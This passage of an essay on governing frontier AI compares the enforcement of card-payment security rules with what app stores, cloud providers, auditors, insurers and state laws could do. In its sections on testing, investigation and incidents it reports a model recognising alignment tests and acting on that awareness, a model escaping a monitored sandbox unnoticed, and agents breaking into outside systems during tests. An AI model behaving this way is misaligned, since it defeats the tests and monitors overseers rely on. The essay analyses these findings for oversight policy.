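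Tsai, a software developer, argues that Apple's reviewers can only catch this kind of deception afterwards. A safety check on a frontier model would have the same problem, because a chatbot app mostly gives users access to a model on the developer's servers, and the developer can replace that model the day after Apple approves the app. A store would have to repeat its tests, or require notice of every major change to the model.

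Reviewers also reject apps that may be harmless. In *I would like advice on how to address Guideline 1.1*, a post on Apple's developer forum, the developer of an AI app for trying on clothes says Apple rejected it as objectionable. The developer says the app prohibited photos of other people and used only the phone's front camera. This is one developer's account, but Apple's reviewers would have had trouble telling such an app from one that undresses people.

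Phillip Shoemaker, who used to run Apple's review team, says he kept the rules vague on purpose so that reviewers could judge new kinds of apps. He now thinks the vagueness has become a trap. Tsai quotes him describing an AI photo developer whose account Apple closed for manipulative or misleading behaviour. Apple's letter to the developer named no app, date or screenshot. Shoemaker says a separate fraud team used to decide such cases, but that reviewers have closed accounts themselves since about mid-2026. Genesco made a similar complaint about Visa.

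San Francisco's city attorney, David Chiu, gave the stores a stronger reason to act. TechSpot's *San Francisco warns Apple and Google to stop profiting* (2026) reports that he sent Apple and Google cease-and-desist letters in July. California lets victims sue third parties that help create deepfake pornography, and the letters warned of civil penalties, according to InternetUA's *Apple та Google мають видаляти додатки для оголення зображень людей* (2026). A law like this makes the store pay for some of the harm, much as the card brands' loss recovery makes an acquirer pay.

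### Apple's private threat to Grok

The two app stores faced a much larger developer when Grok users began flooding X with sexualised images of real people. EPIC, an American privacy group, cites an estimate of 3 million sexual deepfakes in 11 days, including 23,000 that depicted children. On 9 January, three Democratic senators, Ron Wyden, Ben Ray Luján and Edward Markey, asked Apple and Google to remove X and Grok until X had fixed the violations, according to Reuters' *Democratic US senators demand Apple, Google take X and Grok off app* (2026).

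Neither app disappeared, and for three months Apple seemed to have done nothing. NBC News then obtained a letter that Apple had sent the senators on 30 January. The Next Web's *Apple secretly threatened to pull Grok from the App Store* gives this sequence:

1. Apple found that both apps broke its rules and asked their developers for a plan to moderate content.
2. xAI submitted an update, and Apple rejected it because the changes "didn't go far enough".
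3. Apple reviewed new versions of both apps. It decided that X had largely fixed its problems but Grok had not.
4. Apple rejected the Grok update and warned that it could remove the app.
5. xAI made more changes, and Apple approved a later version.

Rejecting an update is a useful sanction because it does almost no harm to the store. The existing app stays available, but the developer can't release new features on iPhones until it satisfies the reviewers.

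Apple's threat probably contributed to the restrictions xAI announced in January, such as limits on editing images of real people, but it was not the only pressure on xAI. Indonesia and Malaysia had temporarily blocked Grok, and Britain's communications regulator had opened an investigation. NBC News found that users could still get around some of the restrictions by rewording their requests. Grok was still available in October, according to CaraComp's *Deepfake Protection* (2026).

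heise online's *Grok allegedly close to App Store expulsion* describes a suspicion that the stores go easier on rich developers with large audiences. The senators raised a related point, contrasting the stores' treatment of Grok with their speedy removal of other apps. Apple's letter shows that it did enforce its rules, but it gave xAI several chances while Grok remained on sale. It also kept the dispute private, so other developers couldn't learn from it what Apple would tolerate.

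Apple had legal reasons for caution. Nolan (2025) reports in *Elon Musk broadens his long-running feud with OpenAI's Sam Altman* that Musk accused Apple in August 2025 of favouring ChatGPT over Grok in its store and threatened to sue. xAI sued Apple and OpenAI later that month. Removing Grok in January would have given xAI another grievance to take to court.

The revenue each side would lose also matters. Suppose customers of the consumer-focused developer described earlier pay $3 billion a year through Apple's store, and Apple keeps 20%. The developer receives $2.4 billion. If Apple removed the app and half of these customers subscribed on the developer's website instead, the developer would receive $1.5 billion, ignoring card fees. It would lose $900 million a year, so following a safety standard that cost $500 million would be worthwhile only if the developer thought the chance of removal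 was at least 56% each year. Apple would lose $600 million a year. Visa and Mastercard together would lose only $18 million by refusing all card payments on the developer's website.

### Laws that open the app stores

App stores are powerful partly because phone owners have few other ways to install apps, and courts and legislatures have been changing this. The European Union's Digital Markets Act has required Apple to allow other app marketplaces since March 2024, and Japan has a similar law. In the United States, the games company Epic sued both Google and Apple. In the Google case, a jury found in December 2023 that Google had an illegal monopoly over the distribution of Android apps. In the Apple case, a federal judge ordered Apple in April 2025 to let apps link to outside payment pages without paying it a commission. An appeals court upheld most of that order in December 2025 but said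 Apple could seek some fee.

Apple still checks iPhone apps that European and Japanese users get outside its App Store, but under fewer rules. The April 2026 edition of its guidelines applied the bans on hidden features and several kinds of physical harm to these apps, but not most of the rules on offensive and user-generated content. The developer of an AI app that Apple rejected as offensive could therefore look for another marketplace in Europe. In October, Apple said it would also block apps that facilitate human trafficking or child exploitation from distribution outside the App Store.

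Outside payment links make developers less dependent on a store's billing, but they also mean the store loses less commission when it removes an app. The store might therefore be slightly more willing to enforce its rules, though its threats would matter less to developers.

Competition law also affects the stores' motives. Apple has defended its control over iPhone apps partly by arguing that it keeps users safe. In their letter, published by Senator Wyden's office, the senators warned that leaving Grok alone would undermine the stores' claims "in public and in court". Apple therefore has a motive for policing apps that card brands do not share, but that motive weakens if Apple loses the argument and has to open its store anyway.

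### Direct sales, open weights and internal use

A frontier developer that loses a distributor can still sell its model directly. Apple suggests in its guidelines that developers who don't like its rules use the web instead. A business that can't buy a model through Microsoft can buy access from the developer, though it may need a new contract and a security review. A small software company could switch in an afternoon, but at a bank or hospital these steps could delay the sale by months.

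Open-weight models are harder to stop because every download creates a copy that works without the repository. In June 2022, Hugging Face blocked access to GPT-4chan, a model that a YouTuber had trained on hateful posts from the message board 4chan. People had already downloaded it more than 1,000 times, and copies circulated elsewhere. Users can also move banned models to another site. After Civitai banned models that depict real people, users uploaded more than 5,000 of them to Hugging Face, 404 Media reported in July 2025.

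A repository can still make a dangerous model harder to find, which may deter casual users. It would do more good by checking models before the first download, perhaps by holding very large new ones until an outside tester had reported. But a developer could avoid the check by putting the files on its own website or sharing them through a peer-to-peer network.

Distributors have no say over a model that its developer uses only internally. A developer can use a model to write software and run experiments for months before offering it to customers, or never offer it at all. If someone stole the model during that time, or it damaged other companies' systems, distributors would have had no listing to refuse. For example, the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were running in a test rather than in a service for customers.

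### The conditions applied to distributors

| Condition | Distributors and frontier developers |
|---|---|
| The service has few substitutes | Partly met for phone apps, otherwise mostly unmet |
| The gatekeeper bears the harm | Mostly unmet, though deepfake laws are changing this |
| Someone can see breaches and trace them | Met for many sexual images, rarely for dangerous abilities |
| Someone can check compliance | Partly met for marketplaces that run the model, harder for app stores |
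| Sanctions are graduated | Met: previews, rejected updates, removal and closed accounts |
| No single customer is too large to lose | Largely met for app stores, less so for cloud marketplaces |
| Rival gatekeepers apply the same rule | Met on paper for nudify apps, unmet for safety testing |

Cloud marketplaces are the most promising distributors for enforcing safety standards. They can test a model before listing it, control which version they run, and stop serving it if something goes wrong. Their customers include banks and hospitals, which already ask suppliers for security documents and might welcome an outside safety report. A marketplace could require that report before listing a model, limit models without one to a private preview, and require developers to report serious incidents promptly. These terms could give a developer that sells mainly to businesses a stronger incentive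 than a card brand could, although the largest developers could still sell directly.

App stores are better at dealing with harm users can see and report, such as sexual deepfakes. They could also ask app makers to name the model they use and show its safety certificate, if an independent body issued one. That would put some pressure on AI developers whose models run inside thousands of apps, but the certificate would have to cover later versions of the model as well as the one the reviewers saw.

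## What an AI equivalent of PCI DSS would need

In the card system, PCI SSC writes the standard, assessors check compliance, forensic investigators examine thefts, and the card brands calculate losses and impose sanctions. Various organisations already do parts of these jobs for AI, but none has a card brand's power to make a developer cooperate.

| Role | In card payments | Nearest candidate in AI | Main weakness |
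|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | PCI DSS | General security standards and developers' own safety frameworks | Few rules for AI training, and no reliable test of behaviour |
| Author | PCI SSC | Standards bodies and industry groups | Developers may end up writing their own rules |
| Assessor | Approved assessors and scanning vendors | Nonprofit, commercial and government testers | They need the developer's permission |
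| Investigator | Approved forensic investigators | The same testers | No right to see evidence |
| Measure of loss | Exposed accounts and recorded fraud | Insurance claims | Much of the harm may never lead to a claim |
| Sanctions | Fines, loss recovery and exclusion | Less computing power, then none | Suppliers don't want to lose large customers |
| Appeal | The brand hears the bank | Arbitration | Evidence may be secret |

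### Security rules that an assessor can check

An assessor can check most of PCI DSS from records, such as the date a merchant installed a critical patch. Rules against the theft of AI models could be equally concrete, though some would have to be new. *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, compares widely used security standards with the needs of a data centre that trains frontier models for a single owner. It finds that none of them was designed for this work, though many of their rules still apply.

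The think tank's list of gaps suggests what the missing rules might look like.

| Gap | A rule that could fill it |
|---|---|
| Checkpoints, the copies saved during training, are both backups and portable copies of the model | Restrict access to checkpoint storage and log every copy |
| Most data moves between machines inside the cluster, too fast for ordinary inspection | Record which extra protections replace that inspection |
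| The network that manages the machines can control all of them | Isolate it and ask for more than one proof of identity |
| A few hardware makers supply most of the built-in software | Vet each supplier and verify updates before installing them |
| Companies have no common terms for events such as the theft of a model | Adopt a shared list of incidents, with a response plan for each |

The think tank recommends adding rules like these to a catalogue of security controls from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). This would be much quicker than writing a new standard, and assessors already know the catalogue.

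An AI security standard would have to protect against stronger attackers than PCI DSS does, because foreign governments may want to steal a frontier model. Theft would also be harder to detect than it is with card data, because a government could run a stolen model in its own data centre for years without anyone noticing. Routine inspections would therefore matter more than they do for cards, and the inspectors would need to be better than the scanners that Rahaman and colleagues tested.

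### Tests of how a model behaves

A secure model can still be dangerous, so a safety standard would also need tests of behaviour. Testers can give a model many chances to do something harmful and count its failures. If it never fails, a common statistical rule gives an upper limit, with 95% confidence:

highest plausible failure rate ≈ 3 ÷ number of tests

After 1,000 tests without a failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 0.3%. At that rate, a model that handled a million similar requests a day would fail 3,000 times. Testers can lower this limit by running more tests, but only if the model behaves the same way in tests as in ordinary use.

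That assumption is getting harder to defend. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tested a version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release. In 96% of cases, the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as intended. The figure appears in a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控* (2026).

A model can consider this possibility and still behave normally, so the 96% doesn't show that the test results were wrong. Anthropic's audit found stronger evidence of an effect. An AI judge scored evidence about Mythos 5.2's internal activity and found that awareness of being tested had shaped a substantive choice in 43% of the audit transcripts, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5 (cheema, 2026, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*). But cheema complains that Anthropic hardly estimates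 how the model's behaviour changed, or whether it became better or worse. Without that estimate, an assessor can't tell how far to trust a good result.

PCI DSS has a milder version of this problem, because merchants used to tighten their security as the yearly check approached. The card brands can partly rely on fraud data from the rest of the year. An AI standard could similarly require developers to monitor models in ordinary use and let assessors examine a random sample of the records.

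Monitoring has weaknesses too. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of the properties that make models easy to monitor are weakening, some faster than AISI expected. In one AISI experiment, researchers told models to try to escape from a simulated sandbox, an environment that restricts what a model can do, while a monitor watched their actions but not their written reasoning. In the least protected version, 45% of Mythos 5.2's attempts succeeded without triggering an alarm, compared with under 15% for earlier models. It refused to try in 64% of runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs. The researchers had switched off its usual safeguards. According to 凤凰网科技, the monitor still caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions.

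A standard could require a developer to run certain tests, disclose signs that the model recognised it was being tested, and keep monitoring the model after release. An assessor could check whether the developer had done all of this. Certifying that the model is safe would be a much stronger claim, which current tests can't support.

### Limits based on capability

The more card payments a merchant takes, the more proof of compliance the card brands require. An AI standard would need a similar measure, so that the most capable models get the most scrutiny. Computing power is the easiest measure for a cloud provider to see, but developers keep finding ways to train better models with the same amount.

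In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman argue for limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026) explains in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that developers would have to show they had adequate safeguards before passing each limit.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity as the measure. It shows how well a model predicts text after the first stage of its training, called pretraining:

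loss = average of −ln(probability the model gave to the correct next token)

perplexity = e^loss

Lower perplexity means better predictions. A model that always gave the correct token a 25% chance would have a loss of 1.39 and a perplexity of 4. At 50%, its perplexity would be 2. To compare developers fairly, someone would have to test every model on the same unpublished text and adjust for differences in how models split text into tokens.

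Pachocki also published OpenAI's results, although he acknowledged this would help competitors see where the company stood. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, calls perplexity a good candidate for one of several measures. He quotes a researcher who considers it much better than computing power alone, because more efficient training is an important part of recent progress.

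Anthropic responded within days in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Kaplan (2026) published the company's own loss figures and offered to work on shared measures, but argued that loss has serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit. Loss does not measure the effects of reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining. Developers could also manipulate the measure, and a limit based on it would encourage them to rely more on reinforcement learning.

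Kaplan's objection is strong against a limit based on loss alone. A developer could stop pretraining just short of the limit and spend the rest of its budget on reinforcement learning, making the model far more capable without changing its official loss score. Loss would be more useful as one of several triggers for outside testing. A standard could also set thresholds for computing power and performance on difficult tasks, so that a developer couldn't avoid testing by manipulating one measure.

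Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes three other measures: how much AI research AI systems do, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the developer divides its computing power. Outside evaluators would monitor all three. These measures also cover models that a developer never releases, which a rule based on sales would miss.

### Who would write the standard

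The companies that founded PCI SSC wrote rules mainly for others to follow. The closest industry body in AI is the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. If it wrote a binding standard, developers would largely be regulating themselves. A closer copy of PCI SSC would give the votes to cloud providers, insurers and large customers, and let developers comment on drafts, as merchants do. Microsoft and Google would still vote on rules they had to follow, because they are both cloud providers and developers.

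Mueller and Yoo (2025), in *Taking Standards Seriously*, argue that voluntary private standards are the most promising realistic way to govern AI. They compare such standards with traditional regulation on four points:

- Many bodies can try different rules, and companies can adopt the ones that work.
- People who know the technology can help to write them.
- A standards body can revise a rule faster than a legislature can.
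- A standard can spread across borders without a treaty.

They call this approach "second-best" because no real institution can be perfectly democratic, expert, fast and effective at once. They accept that private standards aren't binding and that industry can capture the process, but think careful design and government support can keep these problems under control.

PCI DSS supports Mueller and Yoo's argument about speed and reach, and shows that contracts can make a voluntary standard binding. But those contracts exist because careless merchants cost the card networks money. Their argument is therefore more useful for deciding who should write an AI standard than for explaining why a developer would follow an expensive one.

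*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes a voluntary scheme in which private bodies authorised by the government would certify developers that met a heightened standard of care. Developers would have a reason to comply because certification would protect them from tort claims (lawsuits for harm) when customers misused their models. Nevada's law on PCI DSS similarly offers protection from liability in return for compliance.

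The value of this protection depends on how much a developer expects to pay without it. If certification costs $20 million and would save a developer $50 million a year in expected claims, the developer will probably join. If courts rarely hold developers responsible for their customers' crimes, the protection is worth little. The protection also removes some of the pressure that liability puts on a developer, so the certifier's standard has to improve safety at least as much as the lawsuits would have.

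Ball wants several certifiers to compete, under government supervision and with safeguards against a race to the bottom. Competing PCI DSS scanners certified an online shop full of serious flaws, which gives some reason to worry about such a race. The government would need to test the certifiers, perhaps by giving each one the same deliberately flawed model, and withdraw authorisation from those that missed too much.

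He also recommends regulating the developer instead of each model. Developers change their models almost weekly, so a certificate for one version soon goes out of date. A certificate for the developer could cover its security, internal models and process for approving changes, much as PCI DSS covers a merchant's whole card system.

### Assessors and the access they get

Several organisations are trying to build an auditing profession for AI. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit that former OpenAI adviser Miles Brundage launched in January 2026, studies how outsiders should audit frontier developers. It has proposed four levels of assurance, from a short audit with limited access to continuous checks that could withstand deception. AVERI was set up to develop and promote auditing methods rather than sell audits, so its influence depends on whether others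 adopt those methods.

AIUC-1 is closer to a working copy of PCI DSS, but it applies to companies that supply AI agents to businesses. The start-up behind it, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, combines the standard with outside audits, regular technical tests and insurance. The voice company ElevenLabs got insurance for its agents through the scheme in early 2026. A business can use AIUC-1 to judge whether a supplier's customer service agent is likely to leak data or invent a refund policy. The standard doesn't cover the training of frontier models or most of what developers do internally.

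Frontier developers have mostly made their own arrangements with assessors. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models, reviewed parts of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. Anthropic could redact the review or veto its publication but did neither, according to *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). METR worked only from the company's internal report.

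In October, Anthropic agreed to much better terms. *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026) announced that a METR team would get access similar to an employee's. *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026) reports that the team's six researchers have company laptops, office space and internal tools. Anthropic can no longer veto their findings. It can demand redactions only in narrow categories agreed in advance, such as customer data, and METR can publicly say whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

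This access goes well beyond a yearly PCI DSS assessment. Anthropic compares it to regulators placing examiners inside large banks, but a bank, unlike Anthropic, can't dismiss its examiners. Anthropic had also signed a White House accord in which AI companies pledged to work with outside auditors or evaluators, but the pledge gives METR no right to enter if the company changes its mind.

Who pays the evaluators is another problem. In September, Anthropic chose the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator, and each company expected to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Stanciuc notes in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026) that Anthropic would prefer pooled or government funding, which doesn't exist yet. Accenture is also the largest user of Anthropic's coding tool. No common standard determines what such evaluators may see or must report.

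Anthropic says evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it. Accenture probably doesn't depend on Anthropic's fees. Even if it received the whole $1 billion, that would be about $200 million a year, or roughly 0.3% of its revenue. Accenture's use of Anthropic's products is a greater concern, because a harsh report could damage a business relationship that matters to both companies.

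A contractual standard could weaken these ties cheaply by having each developer pay into a shared fund and the standards body assign an assessor from an approved list. Assessors would then have less reason to please a developer, since a lenient report wouldn't win them the next job. The current shortage of qualified assessors would limit how often the body could rotate them. In a little over two weeks that autumn, METR alone published two reviews of Anthropic's risk report and a test of OpenAI's internal monitoring.

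### Who investigated the Hugging Face break-in

METR's investigation of the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI agents relied much more on the company involved than a card investigation does. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (METR, 2026) describes the terms of the investigation.

| Question | Card breach | METR's investigation at OpenAI |
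|---|---|---|
| Who had access? | An approved firm that examines the merchant's systems | Two METR employees and a contractor, for six days on OpenAI's premises |
| Who paid? | The merchant or its bank | OpenAI paid no fee but gave free use of its models, worth about $400,000 |
| Who received the findings? | The card brand, directly | OpenAI received a private report, and the public then got a version that OpenAI could redact |

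OpenAI gave the investigators about 1,300 agent transcripts and a large collection of the agents' messages. The investigators also questioned nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. The investigators couldn't search the company's systems themselves or run the main model involved, which OpenAI had locked away. OpenAI provided more data when they asked and invited them back twice.

METR stated that the redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions, except where it noted otherwise in its report. It also admitted that some of its drafting and redaction decisions were affected by worry about discouraging other developers from inviting investigators. A card investigator has less reason to worry about this, because a merchant can't refuse an investigation without risking its ability to take cards.

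According to The Decoder, METR says future investigators need stronger rights to run the models involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. A cloud provider could write these rights into its contract. Public authorities may still need a separate right to the findings, since Hugging Face, the victim, had no say in the terms of METR's work.

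Preparing for an outside investigator can itself uncover incidents that a company has missed. Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts for cases in which its models had broken into real computer systems during tests, and reported three in July 2026. While collecting material for METR in August, it found a fourth incident, from January, in transcripts that its search had missed, according to *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

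### Losses that someone can charge back

Card fraud losses are unusually easy to charge to the careless merchant, because every fraudulent payment has an amount and a chain of contracts links the issuer to the merchant. AI harms vary widely in how closely they match these two features.

| Harm | Can anyone count it? | Can anyone trace it to a developer? | Could insurance or a bond pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
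| An agent deletes a customer's database | Yes | Usually | Yes |
| A model breaks into another company during a test | Mostly | Yes, if records survive | Yes, up to a limit |
| Scammers write more convincing messages | Only roughly | Rarely | Hardly |
| A model helps someone start an epidemic | Not fully | Perhaps | Only a small part |

Diffuse harm is hard to compensate because each loss is small and has several causes. If scammers used AI to take $20 each from 10 million people, the total would be $200 million, but few victims would sue over $20. The scammers might have used three companies' models, and might have fooled some of the victims without AI. Nobody could say how much each developer owed.

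With catastrophic harm, the cause might be clear, but the loss could be larger than the developer's entire value, and some losses can't be repaid at all. Insurers also can't use past claims to set a price. If an insurer thought the yearly chance of a $100 billion disaster was 0.1%, the expected cost would be $100 million a year. But if the true chance could be anywhere from 0.01% to 1%, the expected cost could be anywhere from $10 million to $1 billion a year. The insurer would also need $100 billion available.

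Insurance therefore best suits medium-sized losses. A policy could cover the cost of investigating a break-in, repairing customers' systems and paying outsiders' claims, up to perhaps a few hundred million dollars. In October 2025, the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had obtained cover of up to $300 million for new AI risks, though one source disputed the amount. The newspaper reported the following month that several large insurers had asked American regulators to let them exclude AI risks from some business policies.

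An insurer could also act as a gatekeeper. Because it would lose money if the developer were careless, it would have reason to require a security certificate or charge more to a developer without one. But that incentive would be limited by the most it had agreed to pay out, and it would have to compete with insurers that had looser requirements.

A bond would guarantee some money for victims even if the developer went bankrupt. The developer would deposit, say, $1 billion with a neutral bank, which would pay victims after an arbitrator confirmed the cause and amount of their losses. If setting that money aside cost the developer 5% a year, the annual cost would be $50 million. The bond would work for a break-in with identifiable victims, but it would cover only 1% of a $100 billion disaster.

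A US statute requires each nuclear reactor operator to buy about $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more than that, all operators must contribute to a shared pool, which brings the total coverage to about $16 billion. Operators have a reason to watch each other because one operator's accident could cost the others money. AI developers could create a similar pool by contract, but the most reckless developer could decline to join.

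### What state laws could supply

Three American states have passed laws that could fill some of these gaps.

| Law | Takes effect | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | Published safety frameworks, incident reports within 15 days and protection for whistleblowers |
| New York's RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | Published safety frameworks and incident reports within 72 hours |
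| Illinois's SB 315 | Start of 2027 | Yearly independent audits from 2028 |

California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework, so a cloud provider doesn't have to write one for each developer. Its contract can require the developer to follow the published framework, and an assessor can check whether the developer did. The weakness is that the developer chooses most of what the framework contains. SB 53 also requires large developers to address catastrophic risks from models they use only internally, which distributors can't see.

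New York's shorter deadline suits a contract better, because a provider may need to isolate an attacked data centre within days. The RAISE Act applies to frontier developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to *New York RAISE Act* (2026), by the payments news site The Paypers. The maximum fine is 0.005% of yearly revenue for a developer with $20 billion in sales. Like the small fines Visa imposed on Genesco's banks, such a fine matters mostly because it puts a violation on record.

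Illinois's SB 315 could contribute the most. In July 2026, the law firm Morrison Foerster described it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. From 2028, a cloud provider could ask a developer for its audit report instead of arranging its own audit, as an acquirer asks a merchant for its assessment. The provider could also slow down a customer whose audit found a serious problem. The audits' usefulness will depend on their methods, so AVERI's work on levels of assurance could matter more once the law creates demand for auditors.

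Unlike cloud contracts, these laws apply to developers that own their data centres. They also give every supplier the same public facts, so each can decide whom to refuse without making an agreement with competitors that could be an illegal boycott. But none of the three laws requires cloud providers or chip suppliers to refuse service to a developer that fails an audit, so suppliers would still need their own reason to refuse. A federal law could also replace the state rules.

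### A model contract and where it would fail

Suppose a medium-sized developer rents computing power from one cloud provider for $500 million a year and would need six months to find enough chips elsewhere. The following contract combines the most practical parts of the card system. All its amounts are invented.

| Clause | What the developer accepts | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Security | An outside certificate before it uses more than 20,000 connected chips, renewed each year | $5 million a year |
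| 2. Testing | Outside tests for dangerous abilities before it releases a model or uses one widely inside the company | $15 million a year |
| 3. Assessor | A neutral body assigns the assessor and pays it from the developer's fees | Included above |
| 4. Incidents | Notice within 72 hours of discovering a serious incident | The provider's actual extra costs if notice is late |
| 5. Investigation | Access to models, transcripts and staff for an investigator who reports to both sides at once | Up to $10 million per incident |
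| 6. Losses | Payment of proven losses that a security failure causes the provider and its other customers | Up to $250 million, with a bank guarantee for the first $100 million |
| 7. Sanctions | Less computing power, in steps, for as long as a violation continues | See below |
| 8. Appeal | An arbitrator sees the evidence and decides within 15 business days | The loser pays up to $500,000 |
| 9. Pass-through | The same security duties for any contractor that holds a copy of the model | None |

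If the bank guarantee carries an annual fee of 1%, the developer pays $21 million a year, about 4% of its rent, when nothing goes wrong. It would probably accept this if the provider offered a small discount or priority access to scarce chips.

The seventh clause replaces large fines, which courts might treat as penalties and refuse to enforce. The provider reduces the developer's service while the developer keeps paying rent, but the provider must refund whatever it earns by renting the idle chips to someone else. If nobody else rents them, the developer's cost rises as follows.

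| Days since the violation | Service withheld | Rent wasted in this period | Total so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 14 | None, only a warning | $0 | $0 |
| 15 to 44 | 10% | $4.1 million | $4.1 million |
| 45 to 74 | 50% | $20.5 million | $24.7 million |
| 75 to 104 | 100% | $41.1 million | $65.8 million |

A developer that skipped the $15 million tests to save money would lose more than that by day 60, and the delay to its models would add to the loss. This contract should therefore work for a late report or an expired certificate, as long as the provider uses the seventh clause.

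The provider may not want to. Suppose it sees a 1% yearly chance of a security failure that would cost it and its other customers $300 million. The developer would cover $250 million of this, so the provider's expected loss is $500,000 a year. If a pause created a 10% chance that the developer would leave when the contract ended, and the provider made $100 million a year from the account, pausing would reduce its expected profit by $10 million a year. Because the sixth clause makes the developer cover most of the loss, it removes most of the provider's reason to enforce the seventh.

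One remedy is to give the bank or insurer behind the guarantee the right to demand a pause after a failed assessment. It would have $100 million at stake and earn only a modest fee from the developer, so it would be less tempted to ignore the problem. A provider could accept this more easily than a fine, because it could blame the bank or insurer when the customer complained.

The incident clause only works once the developer knows about an incident. Anthropic found its January incident in August, so a 72-hour deadline would have started about seven months late. The contract could require regular searches of the records, but a developer with hundreds of millions of transcripts would have to rely on AI to read most of them. METR had to rely on AI in this way at OpenAI, and found that its AI assistants made mistakes that took some time to notice.

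The testing clause would have the problem that AISI found. A model could recognise the test, behave well and receive a clean report without either company breaching the contract. Running the same test more often wouldn't help much.

The loss clause leaves out most potential victims. If the developer's model contributed to an epidemic that cost $20 billion, the $250 million limit would equal 1.25% of the damage, and that money would go only to the provider and its customers. The companies could let outside victims claim under the contract, but the developer would then demand a lower limit or a higher discount.

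The contract would also be much less effective once training ended, because the developer could copy the finished model to a cloud provider with no safety terms and release it there without the required tests. The first provider could sue for breach of contract but might be unable to prove any loss.
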